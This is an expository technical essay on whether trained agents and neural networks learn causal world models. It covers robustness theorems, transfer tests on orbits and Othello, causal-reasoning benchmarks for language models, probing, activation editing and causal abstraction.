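Suppose a robot can push a self-closing door that opens on 30% of attempts. We give it a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm first and succeed if the door opens more than k times. When k = 2, the right arm is the better choice, with a 62% chance of success. When k = 3, the left arm is better, with a 65% chance. An observer who sees the robot switch arms can infer that the door opens about three times in ten. Like q in the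 guessing game, k gives the observer something to compare the unknown probability with.

Richens and colleagues prove that such choices determine the probability P of each possible transition from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and an agent that always does as well as possible, the bound is 0.065 when n = 101 and 0.0065 when n = 10,001. An agent with a high failure rate must still have learned an accurate model if it maintains that rate on long enough goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model. Its choices may show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely it is to succeed.

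Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The researchers could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, as long as the agent did well on average at long goals.

An agent can learn these probabilities without learning the causal graph. Suppose each state of an environment includes the air pressure and the barometer reading. If an agent knows how likely each combination is after each of its actions, it can plan for any goal that involves them. It doesn't need to know whether the pressure affects the reading or the reading affects the pressure, because both possibilities can give the same transition probabilities. It does need to know this if someone sets the reading by hand. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed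 environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to changed goals.

### Average performance and random choices

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random, and its bound on failure applies to every goal. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proved that an agent with a failure rate below one half can't avoid learning its environment by randomising, although the guaranteed accuracy of the recovered model is lower. A further result needs only goals composed of two subgoals, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to master.

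In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) replaced the worst case with an average over many two-way bets like the robot's. Suppose one bet succeeds with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. An agent that picks the worse bet with probability w succeeds with probability 0.7 − 0.4w, so it loses a fraction 0.4w/0.7 of the best possible result. If it loses at most 5%, it can pick the worse bet at most about 9% of the time. Low average regret therefore limits how often the agent can pick the worse bet, except when the two bets are nearly equal.

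Nayebi uses these choices to recover approximate answers to interventional questions, about how likely each next state is if the agent takes a given action. This method can't recover answers to counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose half of all patients would recover if given drug A, and half would recover if given drug B. In one population, the same patients would recover with either drug, while in another, the patients who would recover with A are the ones who wouldn't with B. If each patient receives only one drug, trials in the two populations give the same results. Yet a patient who recovered with A would also have recovered with B in the first population, but not in the second.

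An agent that has to choose a drug before seeing the outcome gains nothing from knowing which population it is dealing with, so it can have zero regret without this knowledge. To answer the counterfactual question, we would need a structural causal model that specifies how hidden differences between patients affect their response to both drugs. This problem doesn't arise if the outcome of every action is certain.

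### What the agent has to remember

When an agent can't observe the full state of its environment, different hidden processes may look the same on every goal of limited length. Nayebi points out that low regret then doesn't determine the true transition probabilities. It still requires the agent's memory to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions about the goals.

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. For example, two buildings might have identical junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must remember something from before it reached the junction. Suppose the buildings are equally likely, the agent always reaches the junction, a wrong turn lowers its utility by 1, and it loses at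 most 0.1 on average in each building. If we ignore any discount for delay, the theorem implies that someone who could read the agent's memory at the junction could identify the building at least 90% of the time.

This conclusion covers the agent's internal state as well as its behaviour, but it is modest. The memory has to distinguish the buildings, and a single bit would be enough for that. It can treat buildings as the same if the same actions are best in them.

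Yamin and colleagues prove a second theorem: the local effects of the agent's actions can be decoded from its memory if that memory is sufficient to predict how well each action would serve a range of additional goals that depend on the next state. Most of the result comes from this assumption, because those predictions are already averages over what the action would bring about. If the additional goals ignore some feature of the next state, the theorem does not imply that the memory contains the action's effect on that feature.

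## Transfer tests of causal knowledge in trained models

No experimenter can try every intervention that the robustness theorems cover, so researchers use transfer tests. They train a network under some conditions, change something, and measure how well it then performs.

### The parts of a transfer test

Setting the dial at random for the barometer network is a simple transfer test. The experimenter changes only the dial, and everything else stays fixed, including the weather, the network's weights and the way we read a forecast from its output. The test also needs a rival learner that did equally well in training but would fail after the change, in this case the dial network.

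If the experimenter also moved the network to a region where storms form at higher pressures, even the pressure network would make mistakes, and we couldn't tell which change had caused them.

Some tests change the task instead of the environment. The network receives the same kind of input but has to produce a new kind of output, so researchers first fine-tune it, which means training it a little more on examples of the new task.

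### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applied to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn such a law.

A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, learned to predict the next position in 10 million simulated sequences, each recording the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position.

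The new task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r². Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the orbits of our solar system, gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. For comparison, they built an "oracle" that received the true positions, velocities and masses and estimated each force from the two most similar labelled points. The oracle did well, so 1% of the forces was enough for a learner that already had the right variables.

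In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force, using about 9,000 systems of one sun and one planet. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same procedure recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

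Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this, because three of the five don't contain the distance r. One depends only on m₁ and another only on m₂. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the sun's mass, so whichever symbol stands for the planet, one of these two formulas is practically constant. The search may have been fitting noise in bad predictions, but either way the network had not learned to predict forces by Newton's law.

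A planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no learner could work out the mass from the path. This doesn't explain the poor results of the first experiment, because the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest was 1, which cancelled out the mass. In the second experiment, they gave the network two labelled points from every test system.

### The inductive bias probe

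Force is only one quantity that a learner of Newtonian mechanics should find easy. Vafa and colleagues also propose a general method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when many fit its data. Unlike the probes described earlier, an inductive bias probe doesn't read activations.

The researcher first specifies a world model, a function φ that assigns each input x a state φ(x). The next step is to make many small datasets D whose labels depend only on the state, and to fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each. This gives a prediction function m_D for every dataset. When there are finitely many states and two possible labels, the probe computes two scores over pairs of new inputs:

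- **Respecting state:** R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))
- **Distinguishing state:** D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

For example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line and moves left, moves right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "stay, stay, right" both end at position 2. A learner that tracks the position should give them the same label, whatever the labels in D are, but one that counts moves to the right could give them different labels. The second score is needed because a learner that gave every input the same label would also label inputs with the same state alike. The researchers assign labels at random, so even two different states share a label half the time. They therefore rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

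For continuous states and outputs, the probe measures how well the prediction for one input can be predicted from the prediction for another:

I(x, x′) = −min over h of E_D[ loss(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′)) ]

Here h comes from a chosen family of simple functions. The researchers compute the same quantity, I*, for an oracle that receives the true state. They then group pairs of inputs by I* and average I within each group. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, the average matches I* in every group.

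For the orbits, the researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose labels were linear functions of the Newtonian state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The results were nearly identical for a network trained on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the masses do affect the paths.

They also tested five types of network on the counter and on the board game Othello. With five positions on the line, an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 for respecting the state and 0.92 for distinguishing it. A transformer scored 0.48 and 0.68 on the same measures. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, even though its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time.

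The networks seem to have learned something coarser than the full board. When fine-tuned to output the board, they often gave wrong answers that still implied the correct set of legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.63 for boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves. A good rival to the hypothesis that the network represents the board is therefore that it represents enough of the board to find the legal moves.

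These experiments changed the network's task without intervening on a planet or a game, so they bear on whether the network reuses one mechanism across tasks. A network could in principle predict correctly where a planet would go after a push and still fail to learn forces from a few labeled examples.

### Learning during the test

Fine-tuning can teach a network the relation that the test was supposed to find in it. One control is to fine-tune a network with random weights in the same way. Vafa and colleagues did this for three new questions about Othello boards. The table shows the transformer's accuracy.

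| Question | Random weights before fine-tuning | Trained on game moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more pieces? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does black have more pieces in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does black have more pieces on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The 99.6% in the last row is weak evidence of what the network knew beforehand, since a network with no prior training on games reached 96.7%. The 20-point gap in the first row is much better evidence that the network had learned something about the board from predicting moves.

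This is hard to reconcile with the probe results. The transformer with random weights scored 0.71 for respecting the state and 0.84 for distinguishing states, no worse than the transformer trained on game moves. When Vafa and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 100 examples to 500, the trained transformer's score for respecting the state fell from 0.70 to 0.58, and its score for distinguishing states rose from 0.62 to 0.85. A single pair of scores is therefore weak evidence of whether a network has learned the board. A ratio of the two scores did correlate with accuracy on the new questions (0.48 to 0.96), but the comparison covered only five types of network.

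### When a failure lies elsewhere

A network may also fail a transfer test because the fine-tuning was unsuitable. The oracle doesn't rule this out, since it receives the state directly and fine-tuning doesn't have to locate it among millions of weights. A stronger control would start with a network that we know computes forces, for instance because it was trained to predict them, and fine-tune it in the same way. If that network also failed, we would attribute the failure to the fine-tuning.

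In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure on orbits to the original training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, initially random, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the network only roughly (R² ≈ 0.86). Without accurate positions, it is hard to compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

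Using the coordinates directly solved this problem, and adding noise to the inputs during training stopped small errors from building up. But these changes alone didn't make the network Newtonian. When the network was given 100 past positions, probes recovered the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only two, probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the parameters of the ellipse.

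We can see why from the approximate rule for the next position, 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)², where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long path, so it must compute a. Two positions are enough only because every orbit in this dataset has the same sun and the same time step. In the data used by Vafa and colleagues, both varied.

The network with the longer record also predicted more accurately, so training for accuracy would favour fitting an ellipse. Liu and colleagues use probes to tell the two kinds of network apart, but an intervention could do so more directly. If someone pushed a planet halfway through the record, it would move onto a new ellipse. A network that fitted one ellipse to the whole record would then make wrong predictions, while a network that used only the last two positions would soon predict correctly again.

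Researchers can also credit an agent's success to the wrong part of it. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied agents that contain a separate component for predicting the effects of their actions. Some agents earned high rewards at simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, even though this component's predictions were inaccurate just a few steps ahead. When one type of agent had to plan using only this component, its reward dropped sharply in the cases where the predictions had been inaccurate. Other parts of the agent had evidently compensated, so success at the task was not evidence that the component had learned how the cart moves.

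### Learning to experiment from records

Lampinen and colleagues ran an early transfer test of a different kind, in which an agent learned to find causes by imitating an expert. The agent transferred the procedure of experimenting first, which provides the information it needs to reach a goal even in a system whose causal links it has never seen.

A harder version had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to try only the marked variables, once each, even for combinations absent from its training. The language model in the same study could not apply the procedure to a new kind of cause when its examples included neither explanations nor reasoning.

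Text often reports the results of experiments, so the answer to a question about a drug or a pendulum may be in a language model's training data.

### Language models in invented worlds

One way around this is to invent a world whose causal relations nobody has written about. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, built hidden structural causal models of greenhouses, data centres and other systems whose output has dropped. The names and units are realistic, but the causal role of each control is assigned at random, so knowledge from text is an unreliable guide. The language model has 15 experiments to find a fix among about 25 controls. The score for a recommended fix a is the share of the best possible improvement that it achieves:

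B(a) = max(0, (U(a) − U(nothing)) / (U(best) − U(nothing)))

U is the expected value of the true objective, which the model never sees. A fix passes if B is at least 0.9. To have its answer accepted, the model must also give a largely correct account of the causes.

GPT-6 Astra had its answer accepted in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. No model repaired more than 6% of the worlds that had two independent causes or needed a different treatment for a subgroup. Judged only on whether its fix worked, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 53% of the time. A simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them succeeded 51% of the time, and random choices 13%. A working fix is therefore weak evidence of sophisticated causal reasoning, though the simple program also relied on experiments.

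Chen and colleagues recorded every experiment, which helps show where the models failed. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control on its own in 94% of worlds but tried a working fix in only 50%. Its failed answers most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Limited memory also hurt performance, as the models normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. In a second set of tasks, which asked specific causal questions, its accuracy was 77% or 41% depending on the program that organised its work. A low score in one setup can therefore understate what a model can do.

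Other tests alter the laws of physics. NewtonBench contains modified versions of known laws from 12 areas. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses it to evaluate a discovery method. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds with features such as invisible particles or forces that periodically change sign. A model places test particles, observes their paths, and submits an explanation and a program that predicts new paths. The strongest of eleven models passed about half the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't give the best explanations, which recalls the network that fitted ellipses. Wiemann and colleagues published only 11 of the worlds, to keep the answers to the rest out of future training data.

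These tests reveal to the model that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed that hint. It placed language models in a simulated room where, for example, heavier objects might fall more slowly, and invited them to explore. A discovery counted only if the model stated the law correctly and its experiments supported it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of runs and eleven other models in none. Telling GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered, and giving it a clue about each scene, raised its success rate to 28.6%.

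Its experiments supported its reports 97.6% of the time, but the reports were often incomplete. In one scene it showed that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance or whether other red balls behaved the same way. In Woodward's terms, it had found a relation but not the relation's domain of invariance. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of runs but never with adequate support. In a control room with ordinary physics, the researchers rejected 36.1% of all reports for claiming an altered law or giving an unsupported explanation. Without this control, a model that reported anomalies everywhere could appear to detect them well.

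A model that succeeds in an invented world has learned the relation during the test, so these tests measure its ability to discover causes rather than causal knowledge already in its weights. To check whether the model can use what it has found, researchers can end the experiments and ask about new cases, as Wiemann and colleagues do with unseen particles. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people and five language models explored 43 small grid worlds and were then scored on new challenges derived from those worlds. People did better than these 2025 models in every world.

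### Questions that a shortcut can answer

Written questions about interventions are much easier to produce than simulated worlds, and a program can generate new ones without limit. CLadder (2023), a popular generator, produces yes-or-no questions, each with a description of a causal graph and some probabilities. Recent language models regularly answer more than 90% of these questions correctly.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a model can solve many of these questions just by comparing how likely the outcome is with and without the supposed cause. This shortcut gives the wrong answer about whether forcing the barometer to read low makes a storm more likely, but it nearly always gives the right answer to CLadder's questions about average effects. Those questions ask about P(Y | do(X)) without testing whether the model can distinguish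 it from P(Y | X).

A random forest, a simple statistical model that does no causal reasoning, reached 87% using superficial features of the text. Deleting the graph and the background conditions reduced the accuracy of five leading language models by at most 4.2 points. This small drop alone isn't conclusive, because a capable reader might guess a plausible graph from the variable names. But even when the researchers deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, accuracy remained 11 to 21 points above chance.

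They suspect that the models have seen CLadder questions in training and learned the generator's patterns. Consistent with this, leading models scored only 48.6% to 52.2% on CounterBench, a similar set of questions from another source. However, the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so CounterBench also has superficial patterns, and the language models were evidently not using the same ones as the random forest. The results discredit CLadder scores as evidence of causal reasoning, but they show less clearly how the models reach their answers.

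Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping a generator secret or, failing that, comparing every language model with a simple model trained on the same public data.

### Choosing changes on which rivals disagree

Even with all these controls, a test covers finitely many changes. A network that passes may fail under the next one, so it helps to choose changes that eliminate as many rivals as possible. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, give a procedure for this:

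1. List all the candidate models that fit the existing data.
2. Find an intervention on which at least two of them disagree.
3. Carry it out and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention below a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates.

The cost measures how far an intervention departs from the observed situation. For the barometer network, suppose there are four candidates. The network forecasts a storm if the pressure is low, if the dial is low, if either is low, or if both are. All four agree whenever the dial matches the pressure. We can edit the network's inputs so that they conflict:

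| Input to the network | Pressure | Dial | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure, high dial | storm | fair | storm | fair |
| High pressure, low dial | fair | storm | storm | fair |

Each row alone leaves two candidates, but together they identify the network's rule. Two interventions are the minimum here, because a yes-or-no result can at best halve the list. In general, separating C candidates with yes-or-no results takes at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case.

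If the true model is on the list and the results are exact, every surviving candidate agrees with it on all permitted interventions up to the chosen cost, including untested ones. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on digits whose colour was linked to their size. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images but disagreed with the shape-based labels after 26% of edits to a single digit. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish what a network was responding to.

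The procedure helps design transfer tests only against rivals that someone has completely specified. Finding the useful intervention that takes the least effort can also be computationally hard. Suppose the barometer network follows the pressure in summer and the dial in winter. If we make both edits only on summer days, we would rule out everything but the pressure rule and wrongly expect it to hold all year. Khanzadeh and colleagues met a similar problem when a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty further interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

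## Testing internal variables by intervening on activations

A transfer test doesn't show what happens inside a network. A probe may find a variable in the network's activations, but even high probe accuracy can't show whether the network uses that variable. Editing the activations can show whether it does.

### Accurate probes with no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for people's birth years in the activations of the language model Llama-2-7B. They used 8,000 prompts that gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit the model predicted gave the decade. A linear probe for birth years picks out one direction in the space of activations. To test a direction, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s. They ran the model on the first person's prompt but replaced the activations' value along that direction with the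 value from the second person's prompt. If the model uses the direction for birth years, the predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

Editing activations with the probe that best fitted the birth years had no effect. The mean squared error between the model's decade and the second person's stayed at 13.7. Editing with a probe that fitted the birth years less well (an error of 0.25 instead of 0.07) reduced it to 7.1.

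The two probes differed only in a penalty λ on large weights, which was 0 for the first probe. Along each principal direction of the activations, a linear probe fitted to n examples has the weight

w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Suppose that along one direction the activations have variance 4 and covariance 1 with the birth year. Along a second direction, the variance and covariance are both 0.0001. Without a penalty, the probe's weights on the two directions are 0.25 and 1, so it relies mostly on the second, even if the tiny covariance there is an accident of sampling. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are 0.24 and 0.001.

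Testing a probe on new data does not reliably expose a bad one. It did so in Llama, where the bad probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, Emneby and colleagues found that the probe without a penalty still had less than a tenth of the other probe's error on new data, even though editing along its directions did almost nothing. They recommend choosing λ by the effect of interventions. Their theory covers probes for continuous quantities, whereas most probes sort inputs into classes.

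### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known early experiment of this kind is in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of squares, such as E6, and learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or told that there was a board.

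The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. This copy made an illegal prediction 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen, though its training games may have reached some of the same positions through other sequences.

A probe with one hidden layer could tell whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then used this probe to edit the board:

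1. Run the network on part of a game and read the board from its activations.
2. Choose a new board that differs in one square, for example with a black disc in place of a white one.
3. Adjust the activations x for the last move by gradient descent, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the mismatch between the probe's reading and the new board and α is the step size.
4. Run the next layer, adjust its activations in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
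5. If the new board has N legal moves, compare them with the network's N most likely moves.

The adjustment uses the probe but not the rules of the game, so it doesn't guarantee that the network will predict the right moves. On 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the adjusted network averaged 0.12 errors per board, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted. The unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the new boards. On 1,000 boards that legal play can't reach, the averages were 0.06 with the adjustment and 2.59 without it.

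The unreachable boards are the stronger test because no game leads to them, so memorised games would contain no continuation for them. The network must have been combining the states of individual squares in roughly the way the rules require.

Li and colleagues edited several layers because a later layer also uses activations that an earlier edit hasn't changed. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* compares the activations to scratch paper, with some layers still computing the board state while others already use it. We may therefore be able to read a variable from one layer but need to edit several to control it.

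Linear probes for the colour of a disc had error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that these probes had been trained to predict the wrong variable. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time. A disc's colour can be worked out from whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is, but not by a linear formula, because changing either one reverses the colour.

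Editing became much simpler with the right variable. Nanda and colleagues added one fixed vector to the activations at each layer, such as the vector for "mine" at the chosen square. This reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc from the board reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the one where the probe first got all 64 squares right. This limits the usual account. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises that account as the network first updating the board and then using it to find the legal moves. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may not need the whole board to find them. Edits to the board still worked in end games, with 0.11 errors, so the board is one cause of the predictions there, though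 apparently not the only one.

Later work has mostly strengthened the evidence for a learned board. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the 74% accuracy of a linear probe for black and white is no better than that of predictions from the placement of the discs alone. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between a similar baseline and perfect accuracy. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) retrained seven families of language models on the game and found further evidence using a method other than probing.

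Researchers also now routinely test new probes by editing the board, as in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026). In *MetaOthello* (2026), transformers learned several games with different rules. Vectors from a probe for one game edited the board of another almost as well as that game's own vectors did, even when the two sets of vectors were only moderately similar. Comparing two probes is therefore not enough to predict how their edits will compare.

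The edits to Othello-GPT were all scored by legal moves, so the results provide little evidence about discs that don't affect which moves are legal. The results are therefore consistent with the coarser board representation that Vafa's fine-tuning tests suggested.

### An interchange intervention, step by step

Gradient descent can push activations to values that no input would produce. An interchange intervention instead copies values that the network computed on a different input. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network small enough to work through by hand. Given two pairs of objects, it answers "agree" if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both.

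The simple model of this task has two internal variables. B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, and B₂ is defined the same way for x₃ and x₄. The answer is "agree" if B₁ = B₂.

The network uses the function ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Its first layer has four units:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄), ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The first two add up to the difference a = |x₁ − x₂|, and the last two add up to b = |x₃ − x₄|. The second layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

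y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of zero means "agree" and a positive output means "disagree". If every input is 0 or 1, y is 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise, so the network always gives the right answer.

The alignment map pairs the first two units with B₁ and the other two with B₂. Two units with equal values mean that their pair matches. We can now test whether the first two units do the work of B₁:

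1. Run the network on the base input (1, 0, 1, 1). Here a = 1 and b = 0, so y = 0.01 and the answer is "disagree".
2. Run it on the source input (1, 1, 0, 1) and store the values of the first two units, which are both 0.
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite its first two units with the stored values. Now a = 0 and b = 0, so y = 0 and the answer is "agree".
4. Make the same exchange in the simple model. B₁ = 1 comes from the source and B₂ = 1 from the base, so the answer is again "agree".

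The exchange produced "agree" by combining a fact about one input with a fact about the other, as the simple model predicts. That answer can't have been carried over from the source, because the network answers "disagree" to both inputs when it processes them normally.

### Causal abstraction

A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions always have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) writes this condition as an equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is

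τ(Run(network after edit i)) = Run(simple model after edit ω(i))

Here τ translates activations into values of the simple model's variables, and ω translates an edit of the network into an edit of the simple model. If we edit the network, run it and translate the result with τ, we must get the same values as if we translate the edit with ω and run the simple model with that edit. The edits must also behave like settings of separate variables, so the order in which we set two different variables must not matter, and if we set the same variable twice, the second setting must replace the first.

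With inputs of 0 and 1, the equality network passes every such test. But for the input (200, 0, 1, 0), a = 200 and b = 1. Both pairs differ, so the simple model's answer is "agree". The network's output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "disagree". The network makes this mistake whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other and neither is zero.

This failure shows that the abstraction has a limited domain of invariance, as the ideal gas law does. It doesn't contradict Geiger, Harding and Icard, who claim only that the abstraction holds for inputs of 0 and 1. Someone who had tested the network only on those inputs would have no warning of the failure.

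The abstraction can also fail under unusual edits. Suppose we set the first two units to 5 and leave b at 0. The two units are equal, so under the alignment map the first pair counts as a match and the simple model outputs "agree". But the network computes a = 10 and y = 0.1, which means "disagree". No input can produce this state, because at least one of the two units is always 0. Interchange interventions never test it, since they copy only values from actual inputs.

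Few trained networks match a simple model perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of exchanges after which the network and the model give the same output. With M possible inputs, fully testing one variable takes M² exchanges, one for each combination of base and source inputs.

A network can answer every question correctly and still have an imperfect score. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that computes "p and q". Its two hidden units are

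- h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q
- h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1. Only p = q = 1 gives such a sum (1.05), so the network is always right. We can pair h₁ with p and h₂ with q, then copy h₁ from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1). The simple model now has p = 1 and q = 1, so it outputs "true". The network's sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". The two outputs differ in six of the 32 possible exchanges, which gives an accuracy of 81.25%.

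The exchanges fail because each unit contains a little of the other input, and the network gets above 1 only with those small contributions. A single training step on one of the failed exchanges raised the score to 100% without changing any of the network's ordinary answers. So researchers can train a network to have a particular causal structure, but a high score is then no longer evidence of what ordinary training would have produced.

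### Distributed alignment search

A low score may mean that the network lacks the variable, or only that we exchanged the wrong part of its activations. A variable can share its units with other variables. For example, if a computer stores 347 as a single quantity, we can still set its tens digit to 9 and get 397. *Causal Abstraction* shows that edits to separate digits behave exactly like edits to separate variables.

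Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with another network for "p and q". Its hidden units are

- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

Suppose a network computes "p and q" with two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which contain p and q rotated by 20 degrees. It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. We compare it with a simple model that stores p and q as separate variables. If we copy h₁ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false" where the simple model answers "true". But if we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are p and q. We can then copy the first coordinate from (1, 1) and reapply the rotation. The units become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the network answers "true".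 With this rotation, every such exchange gives the same answer as in the simple model.

In a large network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions to give each variable. For a base with activations h_b and a source with activations h_s, an exchange through the rotation R gives

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s)

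P₁ selects the dimensions assigned to the variable, and P₀ selects the others. After the exchange, the program compares the network's output with the simple model's prediction and adjusts R to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied this to a network they had trained on the equality puzzle, with random vectors as objects. The network made no errors, even on vectors that were not in its training data. In its first layer, the search found a rotation with an accuracy of 1.00 for the simple model with both B₁ and B₂. An exhaustive search over groups of whole units reached only 0.60. They also looked for the identity of the first object within the dimensions for "the first pair matches", but accuracy stayed near chance (0.5). So the network seems to store the relation between the objects, not the objects themselves. These figures are the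 best of three runs on the data used to learn the rotation, so they may be slightly optimistic.

A flexible search might also find structure that the network doesn't use to solve its task. To test for this, the researchers ran the search on networks with random weights, which performed at chance. The search failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Allowing only rotations limits this problem. Later proofs show that it is much worse when alignment maps are unrestricted.

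Even a perfect score can be misleading about what a variable represents. In a second experiment, the researchers trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". The search found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But a further search divided that variable's dimensions into two parts, one for each word, with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. This showed that the dimensions stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The original test couldn't reveal this, because exchanging both words also exchanges their relation.

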